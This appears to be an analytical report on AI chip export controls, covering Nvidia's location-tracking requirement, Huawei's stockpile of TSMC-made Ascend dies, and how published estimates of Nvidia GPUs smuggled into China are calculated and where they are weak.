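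Fleet Intelligence's limited coverage is a bigger problem than its accuracy. The software runs on somewhat more than 100,000 GPUs, fewer than Megaspeed alone reportedly imported. Nvidia had shipped about 3 million Blackwells by October 2025. Nvidia has given no date for the new requirement. 快科技's *英伟达出手！强制海外客户部署GPU定位工具* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site, reports that Nvidia has also not said whether customers must install the software on equipment they already own. Nvidia will continue to visit sites after delivery.

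Congress may soon require something like this. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December 2026 to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). McGuire expects Congress to pass it by the end of the year.

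The act's effect would depend on which method the department chooses. The draft allows facility inspections, company statements, or automatic location signals, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Front companies already lie on forms, so a signed statement would have stopped none of the alleged schemes. Inspections would be better if inspectors had complete lists and could arrive unannounced, but would still miss small diversions.

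Automatic signals are the most promising of these methods and the most disputed. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm his account. But Nvidia has decided to require location software from its customers, which suggests that tracking is feasible, at least for chips whose owners cooperate.

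The American rule of 16 November 2026 adds a check before chips are shipped. Companies now need a licence to export AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, so officials can ask why a firm with $5.7 million in cash wants billions of dollars' worth of servers. This would probably have caught Megaspeed and OBON. Smugglers can respond by setting up buyers in countries the rule does not cover, but they would need new data centres or a new cover story there.

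These measures do very little about chips that are already in China. American inspectors cannot enter the buildings that house them, and an owner who bought smuggled servers has no reason to install software that reports them. Nvidia could put a location check into a future software update, but the owner could keep the old version or disconnect the servers from outside networks, and the chips would still work.

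A government could still set an upper limit on the number of diverted chips indirectly. It could require every chip sold in Southeast Asia since 2022 to report its location, then subtract the number that reported from the number companies had shipped. The difference would overstate the number diverted because it would also include broken chips, chips in boxes and chips whose owners had ignored the order. It would nevertheless be the first upper limit based on a count of chips across the whole region.

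## How many TSMC-made dies did Huawei obtain?

Outside estimates of how many TSMC-made dies Huawei obtained for its Ascend chips run from "more than 2 million" to about 2.9 million. These dies should be much easier to count than smuggled Nvidia chips, which pass through so many front companies that nobody has a full list. TSMC made the dies for what appears to have been a single customer, so its shipping records must show the total. Neither TSMC nor the US Commerce Department, which is investigating the sales, has published that number.

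Huawei has been making AI chips from these dies since TSMC stopped producing them. Estimates of how many Ascend chips China can make on its own have to exclude those that use TSMC-made dies.

### How Huawei got back into TSMC's factories

TSMC is a foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. It made the original Ascend 910 for Huawei until the United States tightened its restrictions in 2020. American export rules apply to TSMC's Taiwanese factories because their equipment contains American technology, and the company says it has not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020. That left Huawei with SMIC, China's most advanced foundry. When Huawei released the Ascend 910B, some reports said SMIC had made it.

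In October 2024 The Information reported that the Commerce Department had asked TSMC whether it was making AI or smartphone chips for Huawei. TSMC replied that it was ready to "take prompt action to ensure compliance", according to Fortune (2024). The same month TechInsights, a Canadian research firm, took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B processor and found a TSMC-made die. Shilov, in *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments*, writes that suspicion then fell on Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer with ties to Bitmain, which makes cryptocurrency-mining machines. Sophgo had ordered a chip from TSMC that matched the one in the 910B.

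TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo. It also told the American and Taiwanese governments that a chip it had made for a customer might have reached a restricted company, according to TSMC's annual report (Taipei Times, 2025).

Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei and sent TSMC a report meant to clear its name. It seems unlikely that a designer with no connection to Huawei would have ordered a copy of Huawei's die, although the two could have dealt through another company.

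Lennart Heim, who studied Chinese AI at the research organisation RAND, argued that TSMC should have refused the order because the design was plainly for AI and the customer was Chinese. TSMC's general defence, from its annual report as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *TSMC Warns of Limits* (2025), is that its role "inherently limits its visibility" into who ends up using its chips. This is true once a chip has left the factory, but it doesn't answer Heim's objection, which was to a design that TSMC had before making any chips.

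### Has TSMC paid a $1 billion fine?

In November 2024 the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping its more advanced AI chips to China. In January 2025 the department put Sophgo on the same trade blacklist as Huawei.

In April 2025, two people familiar with the US investigation told Reuters that TSMC could have to pay $1 billion or more (*TSMC could face $1 billion or more fine from US probe*). They based this on a rule that allows a penalty of up to twice the value of the illegal sales. The Commerce Department usually begins such a case with a letter that lists the alleged violations and gives the company 30 days to respond, but it had taken no public action against TSMC at the time.

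Some headlines left out the word "could". Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei* reads like news of an actual fine, though the article says no official action had been taken.

The public record suggests that TSMC has not been fined so far. In February 2026 the equipment maker Applied Materials paid $252 million for illegal shipments to SMIC. The law firm Fenwick called this the second-highest penalty in the history of the department's export-control bureau, in *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026). The disk-drive maker Seagate had paid $300 million in 2023, so Applied Materials would have ranked third at best if TSMC had paid $1 billion by then. In August 2026 John Moolenaar (2026), the chairman of the House Select Committee on China, still wrote of a "potential" penalty, and no settlement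 has been announced since.

A settlement could also be much smaller. Applied Materials paid the legal maximum of twice the value of its shipments, but Seagate paid only about a quarter of the value of the drives it had sold to Huawei.

### Could Huawei do it again?

The US government's main response was a new rule for foundries, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Before January 2025, a front company could lie to a foundry about what its chip was for. Under the rule, a foundry must presume that any chip above a certain technology level is a restricted AI chip, unless the designer is on an approved list or the foundry can show otherwise.

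Four months later the Trump administration weakened this rule, apparently by accident, when it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era system of worldwide licences. The foundry rule relied on that system for its licence requirement. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee (2026), complained in a July letter that foundries might again be free to make advanced chips for unvetted intermediaries in other countries. Moolenaar raised the same problem in August, but added that, to his committee's knowledge, TSMC and other foundries had still followed the rule.

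A further rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It narrows the ways a foundry can overcome the presumption when it deals with a designer that is not on the list, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Huawei may therefore have had a legal gap to exploit for about 18 months, but nobody has published evidence that Huawei used it to get more Ascend dies.

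### Two million or three?

| Estimate | Published | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| More than 2 million | March 2025 | Government officials who spoke to Gregory Allen of CSIS |
| Nearly 3 million | April 2025 | Heim's count of TSMC chips that matched Sophgo's order |
| More than 2.9 million | September 2025 | SemiAnalysis |

TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo in October 2024, so all three estimates cover the same completed set of deliveries, which Moolenaar's letter dates to 2023 and 2024. Growth in Huawei's stock therefore does not explain why the later estimates are higher.

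The two estimates may not conflict, since 2.9 million is "more than 2 million". The officials who spoke to Allen may have given only a minimum they were sure of. They may also have counted only working dies, while the analysts included defective ones. However, *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) treats all 2.9 million as usable, which counts against the second explanation.

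The close agreement between Heim and SemiAnalysis only modestly supports the higher figure, because they may have drawn on the same information. Heim was also more careful about where the chips went, saying they "likely" ended up with Huawei.

Moolenaar's letter also cites SemiAnalysis as saying that TSMC made about $500 million worth of wafers (silicon discs that each hold many dies) for Sophgo. That is half of the reported $1 billion penalty, as expected if the maximum penalty is twice the value of the sales. One figure may have been calculated from the other, so they shouldn't count as separate pieces of evidence.

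The $500 million can still serve as a rough check on the dies. Allen calculates that a wafer has room for about 80 dies of the 910B's size. TSMC's price to Sophgo is not public, but suppose it was $10,000 a wafer:

$500 million ÷ $10,000 = 50,000 wafers

50,000 × 80 = 4 million dies

Some dies on every wafer are defective, and the yield is the share that work. TSMC would have needed a yield of about 73% to get 2.9 million good dies out of 4 million, or 50% to get 2 million. When Nvidia moved its GPUs to the same generation of TSMC's technology in 2020, about 41.5% of its dies were free of defects, but TSMC had several more years of practice by the time it worked for Sophgo, and a die with a small defect is often usable. Both counts are believable, and assuming a slightly different wafer price would change the yield each one requires. We can rule out a few hundred thousand dies, or ten million,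 from the money involved, but we can't tell whether Huawei got two million or three.

### From dies to finished chips

Since each 910C uses two dies, the bank, as analysts call Huawei's store of TSMC dies, makes at most half as many 910Cs:

2 million ÷ 2 = 1 million

2.9 million ÷ 2 = 1.45 million

Some of these are lost to defects introduced during packaging, the step that joins the two dies and their memory into one unit. Industry sources told Allen in early 2025 that about 75% of 910Cs worked after packaging.

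Huawei can also use up the bank quickly or slowly, which changes how many chips appear in any one year:

| Dies | Share surviving packaging | 910Cs in total | Per year, over two years | Per year, over three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 100% | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 333,000 |
| 2 million | 75% | 750,000 | 375,000 | 250,000 |
| 2.9 million | 100% | 1,450,000 | 725,000 | 483,000 |
| 2.9 million | 75% | 1,090,000 | 544,000 | 363,000 |

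The same episode could thus add 250,000 chips a year to Huawei's output or 725,000, before SMIC contributes a single die.

Estimates of Ascend production are hard to compare if they don't separate the 910C from the older 910B. The 910C contains two dies and the 910B only one, so 2.9 million dies could make 2.9 million 910Bs or half as many 910Cs. Total computing power would be almost the same, because two 910Bs are about as fast as one 910C.

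If Huawei turns all the stockpiled dies into 910Cs, they will provide about 560,000 H100 equivalents after packaging losses by the officials' count, or 820,000 by SemiAnalysis's. Both figures fall within Epoch AI's range for all the smuggled computing power in China at the end of 2025. Both may be too high, because a 910C is rated at 75% of an H100, but DeepSeek reportedly found that it did only about 60% as much work when serving users.

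### The memory limit

A die is useless for AI without high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers build in stacks and package beside it. Each 910C needs eight stacks. Patel and colleagues estimate that China had obtained 13 million stacks from abroad:

13 million ÷ 8 ≈ 1.6 million

That is the most 910Cs Huawei could finish with foreign memory. If a failed package ruins its memory along with its dies, and 75% of packages survive, the limit would fall to about 1.2 million. Other Chinese chip designers also need HBM, and every stack they used would lower the limit further.

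Most of the memory arrived lawfully. News of planned US restrictions on HBM leaked in the summer of 2024, but the government did not announce them until 2 December and did not require full compliance until the end of that month. SemiAnalysis estimates that Samsung alone sent 7 million stacks to China in those last few weeks, out of 11.4 million in all. Allen, whose sources told him that Huawei had stockpiled at least a year's supply, criticized the policy for losing the element of surprise.

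Using all 2.9 million TSMC dies in 910Cs would take 11.6 million HBM stacks, leaving very little foreign memory for any dies that SMIC made. Patel and colleagues therefore believe that memory, not the supply of dies, would soon limit Huawei. They add that Beijing asked Washington to relax the HBM controls during trade talks but did not ask for more access to TSMC. The request fits their argument, though governments have reasons to disguise what they need.

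Some memory may also have arrived after the controls began. SemiAnalysis described a scheme in which suppliers shipped HBM to China attached to non-working chips, presumably so that someone could remove it. It thinks its reporting ended the scheme, though there could be others.

### How a hidden bank misleads observers

A finished 910C looks the same whether its dies came from Taiwan or Shanghai. In October 2025, a year after TSMC cut off Sophgo, TechInsights opened several 910Cs and found TSMC dies, along with older memory from the Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025).

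The TSMC dies in the 910C samples TechInsights bought are the strongest physical evidence that Huawei was still using its stockpiles. The samples can't establish what share of 910Cs had TSMC dies, because the few tested may all come from the same batch, and Huawei may have packaged them months before TechInsights bought them.

SemiAnalysis's own production figures suggest that the share could have been very large. It estimates that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and would ship 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. If all of the 2024 chips were 910Bs, the two years together required:

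507,000 + 152,000 + (2 × 653,000) = 1.97 million dies

If a quarter of the dies were lost in packaging, Huawei would have needed about 2.6 million. A stockpile of 2.9 million would cover that, so the totals would be possible even if SMIC had supplied no dies, though according to SemiAnalysis it did supply some.

An observer who didn't know about Sophgo could not have told from the number of Ascends on sale that TSMC might have made most of the dies, because SMIC could plausibly have made them all. Allen's sources said in early 2025 that SMIC was getting about 16 good Ascend dies from each wafer, a yield of 20%, and could process about 20,000 wafers a month with this technology. At that rate, 2.6 million dies would take up about a third of this capacity for two years.

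The bank of TSMC dies can also make SMIC's yield look higher than it is. Suppose that SMIC uses 3,000 wafers a month for Ascends and gets 48,000 good dies from them, and that Huawei quietly adds another 48,000 from TSMC. Someone who credits SMIC with all 96,000 will calculate a yield of 40%, twice the real 20%. The *Financial Times* reported a yield of about 40% in February 2025. Allen's sources insisted that it was still 20%, and he suggested that the newspaper's sources had counted partly defective chips. Nobody has shown that TSMC's dies caused the discrepancy, but counting them as SMIC's would produce this kind of error.

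SMIC can still make a substantial number of AI chips. With 20,000 wafers a month at a 20% yield, it could produce about 320,000 good dies a month if it made nothing else. (Patel and colleagues write that this many wafers would give "millions" of dies a month, but that can't be right, because 20,000 wafers hold only 1.6 million dies, including defective ones.) In practice, SMIC also makes Huawei's phone processors and serves other customers. But it was adding equipment quickly, and SemiAnalysis expected SMIC's supply of dies to stop being a constraint by the end of 2025.

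TSMC may also be helping Huawei indirectly. Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei still gets networking chips and server processors from TSMC through shell companies, which would free more of SMIC's capacity for Ascends. This contradicts TSMC's statement that it has supplied nothing to Huawei since 2020, unless TSMC again did not know the real customer.

### How many Ascends does Huawei make?

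Jeffrey Kessler, the US under secretary of commerce, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 Ascend chips that year. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis called that figure "significantly off the mark" and estimated 805,000.

The die counts favour SemiAnalysis. If Huawei had more than 2 million TSMC dies and used about half a million in 2024, it still had about 1.5 million at the start of 2025. Making 200,000 910Cs would have used 400,000 dies, or a little over 500,000 with packaging losses. It would be strange for Huawei to leave the remaining million or so in storage while Chinese companies were short of AI chips and China had millions of memory stacks. This argument relies on SemiAnalysis for the memory and 2024 output figures, but the figure of 2 million dies comes from officials.

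Kessler's figure of 200,000 makes more sense if it covered only chips with new dies from SMIC. The two estimates would then measure different things, and Huawei could have made several hundred thousand more Ascends from its stockpile of TSMC-made dies. The 200,000 would be more useful for judging how far China's own factories had come, and the larger number for judging how much computing power Chinese companies were receiving that year.

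SemiAnalysis predicted that Huawei's output would collapse in 2026 because China's foreign memory would run out by the end of 2025, leaving Huawei dependent on the Chinese memory maker CXMT. It thought CXMT could make about 2 million memory stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. It estimated that Huawei could have made more than 5 million with unlimited memory.

SemiAnalysis also predicted in September 2025 that Huawei would use up its stockpile of TSMC dies within nine months. That is hard to reconcile with its forecast that Huawei would have enough memory for only 300,000 910Cs in 2026. Those chips would need 600,000 dies, or 800,000 allowing for losses, and SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to supply far more than that. If memory did become that scarce, Huawei had little reason to use up the TSMC dies, and some may still be waiting for memory.

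The prediction about Chinese memory has held up reasonably well. Downing (2026) reports in *China's memory giants have a record year* that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume in late November 2026. But Downing also reports that Huawei is shipping HBM of its own and has not named the source. The memory could come from a small Chinese production line, from the old foreign stockpile or from smugglers. If there is a lot of it, Huawei has made more chips this year than SemiAnalysis expected. Analysts don't know where the memory came from, just as they didn't know where Huawei's dies came from before TechInsights opened a 910B.

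At its annual conference in September 2026, Huawei said it could not make enough Ascend chips to meet demand, even as it brought forward the training version of its future Ascend 960 by three quarters (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). A shortage would be expected if Huawei made only 300,000 chips in 2026, but it could also occur if Huawei made a million, because Nvidia's best products are banned and demand for AI is growing. US officials do not appear to have published a new estimate to replace the 200,000.

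## How is the number of smuggled chips estimated?

Analysts start with the smuggling cases that prosecutors and reporters have uncovered, then try to estimate how many other Nvidia chips smugglers have brought into China. They use this method because no single company's records could show the total.

The most cautious method is to count only chips that appear in documents. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, did this with Southeast Asian trade data and Chinese government records. It found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong or mainland China between 2023 and 2025. It also found 56 chips that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. At that price, the 50 shipments would have held around 450 chips, bringing the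 total to roughly 500.

C4ADS warned that its count almost certainly understates the true volume. The servers in the Super Micro indictment were worth $510 million, 38 times as much as all 50 shipments combined.

Epoch AI's April 2026 model is the most detailed public attempt to include chips that nobody has documented. Its median estimate is 660,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) smuggled through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It counts only chips in China, not those rented abroad.

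Epoch combined two separate estimates. The diversion estimate is based on chips that left lawful supply chains outside China, and the resale estimate is based on the brokers who sell them inside China. Every smuggled chip has to be diverted and then sold, so in theory the two totals should be about the same.

### Adding up the accusations

To estimate diversion, Epoch AI listed the cases from indictments and press investigations in 2024 and 2025, which total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). Super Micro, with about 141,000 H100e, and Megaspeed, with about 111,000, account for nearly nine-tenths of the computing power. The other ten cases range from roughly 10,000 H100s (Aperia) to six A100s (a college student).

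Some of these accusations may be false, and some of the chips may never have reached China. The indictment alleges that "most" of the $2.5 billion worth of Super Micro servers went there but gives a value for only some of those, so Epoch assumed that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth did. For Megaspeed, it assumed that between none and all of the 50,000 chips reached China. It then applied a general discount, assuming that about 80% of what the sources allege is accurate.

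Taking the middle of each range gives a rough idea of the effect:

Super Micro: 141,000 × 0.75 ≈ 106,000

Megaspeed: 111,000 × 0.5 ≈ 55,000

Other cases: about 30,000

Total: 191,000 × 0.8 ≈ 153,000 H100e

So a little over half of the alleged computing power survives the discounts. The last step is to divide by the share of smuggling that ever comes to light, which Epoch puts at about 25%:

153,000 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000 H100e

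Assumptions about Megaspeed alone can change this result substantially. The same calculation gives about 430,000 if none of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China and 790,000 if all of them did.

### From ranges to an interval

Multiplying the midpoints of the inputs gives a single number, with no indication of how wrong it might be. Epoch AI used a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a random value for each uncertain input from a range the analyst has chosen. In one round it might pick 70% for the accuracy of the accusations, 20,000 for the Megaspeed chips that reached China, and 15% for the detection rate. It then calculates the total, and repeats the process many thousands of times with new random values.

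The analyst then sorts the results from lowest to highest. The middle result is the median, and the range left after dropping the lowest 5% and the highest 5% is the 90% interval. The diversion-side estimate has a median of about 530,000 H100e and a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

The simulation only carries the analyst's uncertainty about each input through to the final estimate. It adds no information about smuggling, so running more rounds won't correct for badly chosen ranges.

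### What share of smuggling comes to light?

Most of that interval's width comes from uncertainty about the detection rate. The table below applies different rates to the full 282,000 alleged H100e and to the 153,000 left after the rough discounts above.

| Share of smuggling detected | Total before discounts (H100e) | Total after discounts (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 350,000 | 190,000 |
| 60% | 470,000 | 260,000 |
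| 25% | 1.1 million | 610,000 |
| 10% | 2.8 million | 1.5 million |

The right-hand column covers almost the whole of Epoch's diversion interval, even though only the detection rate changes.

Nobody has measured the detection rate for AI chip smuggling, so Epoch AI based its estimate on studies of other crimes, which found detection rates of about 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. It argued that chip smuggling resembles financial crime more than drug smuggling, because catching a repeat offender exposes their earlier deals. The Super Micro case fits this argument, since a single indictment covered two years of orders.

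The analogy with tax evasion is weak. A tax authority can audit a random sample of taxpayers to estimate how much its normal checks miss, but no government has done the same with buyers of AI chips. Smuggling may also be much more concentrated than tax evasion. If a handful of companies smuggle most of the chips, the share detected depends largely on whether investigators have caught the biggest one.

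Epoch AI also gives two ranges for the rate. The main text has 10% to 80%, while a footnote has 10% to 60% with a median of 24.5%. The simulation probably used the footnote's range, because its median fits a lognormal distribution, which analysts often use for uncertain quantities of this kind. The median of such a distribution is the square root of the product of the range's two ends, which is 24.5% for 10% and 60% but 28% for 10% and 80%. Using 80% as the maximum would mainly affect the low end of the estimate, allowing for a noticeably smaller total.

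A more serious problem with dividing by a fixed rate is that exposing a scheme raises the estimate of unexposed smuggling. Without the Super Micro case, the alleged total would have been about 141,000 H100e, and dividing by 25% would have given 564,000 before discounts. The case added another 141,000 H100e to the alleged total, which doubled the result to 1.1 million and raised the estimate of unexposed smuggling by about three times the size of the case.

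A surprise of that size can justify raising an estimate, since it suggests that smugglers are more ambitious than analysts had thought. But the estimate already included undetected chips, and some of the chips revealed by a new case must have been among them. Counting those chips as detected should raise the detection rate and leave the total unchanged.

The same question applies to the 240,000 banned chips that Alice Huang, formerly of Megaspeed, allegedly helped bring into China. The Information reported the allegation after Epoch had published its estimate. If the chips were all Hoppers, had all arrived by the end of 2025 and did not overlap with Epoch's list, they would raise the alleged total to 522,000 H100e. Dividing that by 25% would give 2.1 million H100e before discounts. If the chips are part of the smuggling that Epoch had assumed was still hidden, its estimate need not change.

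### Counting the sellers instead

Chinese law does not forbid selling chips that the United States restricts, so brokers in China advertise openly and reporters can call them. According to Epoch AI, *The Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors in July 2024 and was in direct contact with 25. *The New York Times* found nearly 100 stores that claimed to sell the chips and spoke to 11.

The resale side of the estimate multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells in a year. Epoch took most of its ranges from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The paper assumes that 38 to 150 sellers were active in 2024, roughly half to double the 70 that reporters had found, and that each sold 17 to 1,000 chips a month, or 204 to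 12,000 a year.

If every input were at the bottom of its range, vendors would have sold about 7,800 chips in 2024. If every input were at the top, they would have sold 1.8 million. Both extremes are unlikely, and values near the middle (in the same multiplying sense as before) give:

75 vendors × 1,560 chips ≈ 117,000 chips

Some Chinese companies arrange their own smuggling without a broker. Epoch assumed that about 82% of the chips go through the market, which raises the total to about 143,000.

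The range for sales per vendor is the weakest part of this calculation. When Grunewald and Fist averaged the news reports, they got only about 200 chips per vendor per year, which is the bottom of the range they used. At that rate, 75 vendors would sell 15,000 chips a year. They extended the range much higher because reporters had also found single orders of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, and because large professional smugglers might avoid reporters altogether. That is reasonable, but it means most of the chips in the estimate are attributed to sellers whose volumes nobody has observed.

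For 2025, Epoch AI widened its estimate of the number of vendors to between 20 and 200, since fewer reporters had tried to count them. It also allowed for much larger sellers between April and July, when the US ban on H20 exports pushed buyers towards smuggled chips. The *Financial Times* had reported that one company, Gate of the Era, sold almost $400 million of chips in that period.

In Epoch's simulation, the vendors share the ups and downs of the market, but their sales also vary individually. Using one sales figure for all the vendors in each round would make them all tiny or all huge, and the range would be far too wide. Picking each vendor's figure independently would make the range too narrow, because the large and small sellers would mostly cancel out.

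The resulting median for both years is about 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The *Financial Times* investigation offers a partial check. It found that more than $1 billion of chips entered China during the H20 ban, which Epoch converts to about 44,000 H100e. A full year at that pace would bring in 176,000, compared with Epoch's combined estimate of 480,000 for 2025. Epoch's figure is right only if the newspaper missed well over half of the trade or if smuggling was much faster in the rest of the year.

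### Why the combined figure is higher and narrower

Epoch AI gave more weight to the diversion estimate because indictments include specific quantities. Yet the combined median of 660,000 is closer to the resale estimate of 700,000 than to the diversion estimate of 530,000.

The combined median is higher than each method's own median because the random results being averaged have a long upper tail. Suppose each method had only three equally likely answers: 200,000, 500,000 and 1.6 million. Each method's median would be 500,000. Averaging every possible pair, with one answer from each method, gives nine results with a median of 900,000, because one high answer greatly raises a pair's average. Epoch's actual distributions are less extreme, so the median rises less.

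Averaging also narrows the interval, because the two methods rarely produce their most extreme estimates in the same round. The narrower interval is justified if the methods' errors are independent, as when two people measure a table with different rulers. Epoch's interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million is very close to what independent errors would produce.

The errors are probably not fully independent. Several cases appear on both of Epoch's lists, and both sides rely heavily on what the same few newspapers chose to investigate. The chips in the *Financial Times* investigation may also overlap with those in the Super Micro case.

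A more cautious way to combine the methods would be to pick one at random in each round, since either might be right. A rough calculation from Epoch's published figures then gives a median of about 600,000 and an interval of about 200,000 to 1.9 million. The median hardly changes, but the low end drops by almost a third.

Epoch says the true total is "almost certain" to exceed 300,000 H100e. The combined model gives less than about a 10% chance of a lower total, but on the diversion side alone the chance is closer to one in five.

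### Do other estimates confirm it?

In June 2025, well before the Super Micro indictment, Grunewald and Fist estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The next major estimate came shortly after the indictment, when analyst Aqib Zakaria wrote ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which put the total through 2025 at 452,000 H100 equivalents.

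| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Total through 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 140,000 chips | not covered | not covered |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000 H100e | 312,000 H100e | 452,000 H100e |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 H100e | 480,000 H100e | 660,000 H100e |

(Epoch's two years do not add up to its total because the medians of separate years generally don't.)

The three estimates share much of the same material, so they support one another less than they seem to. ChinaTalk uses the CNAS figure for 2024 rather than a new estimate by Zakaria, who modelled 2025 with a similar simulation. The resale part of Epoch's estimate reuses the CNAS ranges for vendors and sales. Epoch also thanked Grunewald, Fist and Zakaria for commenting on its report, which is good practice but makes the three groups less likely to err in different directions. If CNAS was wrong about how much a typical vendor sells, all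 three estimates are wrong in the same direction.

Zakaria also counted each of the 140,000 chips as one H100. Grunewald and Fist had assumed that about a third were older A100s, so Epoch AI converts their estimate to about 103,000 H100e. Using that figure would lower ChinaTalk's total to about 415,000.

ChinaTalk's 90% interval for the total, 193,500 to 1,345,000, has a different problem. It is what you get by adding the low ends of the two years and then the high ends:

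17,500 + 176,000 = 193,500

780,000 + 565,000 = 1,345,000

This assumes that if smuggling was near the bottom of its range in 2024, it must have been in 2025 too. Without that assumption, the interval should be narrower.

Most of the gap between Zakaria and Epoch comes from the type of chip. Epoch also compared the estimates by chip count and found them fairly close, at about 378,000 for CNAS and ChinaTalk combined and 466,000 for its own. But Epoch assumed that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, which count for more than twice as much as Hoppers. It based this on the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases and on a *Financial Times* finding that the B200 was the most widely available chip and the most in demand.

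Individual news stories have changed all of these estimates. In 2023, Grunewald and Fist's median estimate for 2024 was 12,500 smuggled chips, assuming a concerted effort. They raised it to 140,000 after newspapers reported on the trade. Zakaria's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after the Super Micro indictment came out.

The indictment also exposed a weakness in the CNAS model. Besides the small vendors, Grunewald and Fist considered a route in which smugglers set up a real cloud company in Southeast Asia, order 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and send a large share to China. They thought there was only about a 20% chance that smugglers were using this route on a large scale in 2024. The two biggest cases on Epoch's list fall mostly in 2025, but they look much more like this route than like a broker with a few hundred chips.

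Grunewald and Fist did collect one piece of evidence that does not depend on sales per vendor. They searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 57 listings for servers with restricted chips and 75 for individual GPUs. Where sellers mentioned their stock, it averaged about 1,200 GPUs for a server listing and 400 for the others:

(57 × 1,200) + (75 × 400) = 98,400 GPUs

They rounded this to 100,000 H100s in stock as of December 2024, but called the data patchy and probably unreliable. The listings are better evidence that the trade exists than of its size. Only one of the three sites ever showed quantities, and a seller can exaggerate its stock, list the same chips twice or offer chips it hopes to buy once it has a customer. On the other hand, the largest deals probably never appear on a public marketplace.

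### The servers that Malaysia didn't record

Customs statistics offer a check that doesn't rely on informants or indictments, because both countries should record any export from one to the other. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz's analysis for Epoch AI, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

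The difference is $3.2 billion. In the Super Micro case, Epoch counted about 80,000 chips for $2.5 billion. At the same price and mix of chips, $3.2 billion would buy about 100,000 chips, or 180,000 H100e. That is a little over a quarter of Epoch's median for all smuggling, which is plausible for one important route. Some press reports attribute a count of two million chips to the trade analysis, but that can't be right, because each chip would then cost $1,600.

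Smuggling could easily produce a gap like this. A smuggler has to deceive Malaysian customs, but has much less reason to deceive Chinese customs about chips that Chinese companies may freely resell. In June 2026, Malaysian officers seized 72 servers that exporters had described in their papers as "computer components", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). If such a shipment got through, Malaysia would record an export of components and China might record an import of servers.

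In one example of the route, Gigabyte has matched the serial numbers of the servers reportedly found in Shanghai to shipments it made to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to The Star's *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer* (2026).

But trade statistics from two countries often disagree even when nothing has been smuggled. An importing country usually records where goods were made, while the exporting country records where the seller is sending them. If a Malaysian factory sells a server to a distributor in Singapore, who then sells it to a buyer in Shanghai, China may record an import from Malaysia while Malaysia records an export to Singapore. The two countries may also classify the same machine differently, or value it differently because only one includes shipping and insurance.

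Customs categories for servers also include machines with no AI chips and machines with chips that Nvidia could lawfully sell to China, such as the H20 until April 2025. The inclusion of lawful servers would not explain why Malaysia failed to record the exports. But if the exports went unrecorded because the servers were resold through Singapore or Hong Kong, lawful servers could make up much of the $3.2 billion.

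Data from earlier years could help separate these explanations. If Malaysian and Chinese records of the server trade already differed this much in 2021, before the United States restricted the chips, smuggling would be a poor explanation. A gap that opened in 2024 and grew as Blackwells became available would be much stronger evidence of smuggling. Analysts could also check whether Malaysia's recorded exports to Singapore and Hong Kong are large enough to include the missing servers.

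Even if the whole gap consists of smuggled chips, smuggling through Malaysia could exceed it. Shipments leave no gap in the server figures if the smuggler describes them as components at both ends or sends them through Hong Kong with false papers.

Imports into Malaysia can't settle the matter either. Taiwan exported almost $1.9 billion of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025 alone, more than four times as much as a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware. That month's exports equal more than half of the two-year gap. Some of those machines may have gone on to China, but Malaysia was also building large data centres, and companies were hurrying to buy before new American rules took effect.

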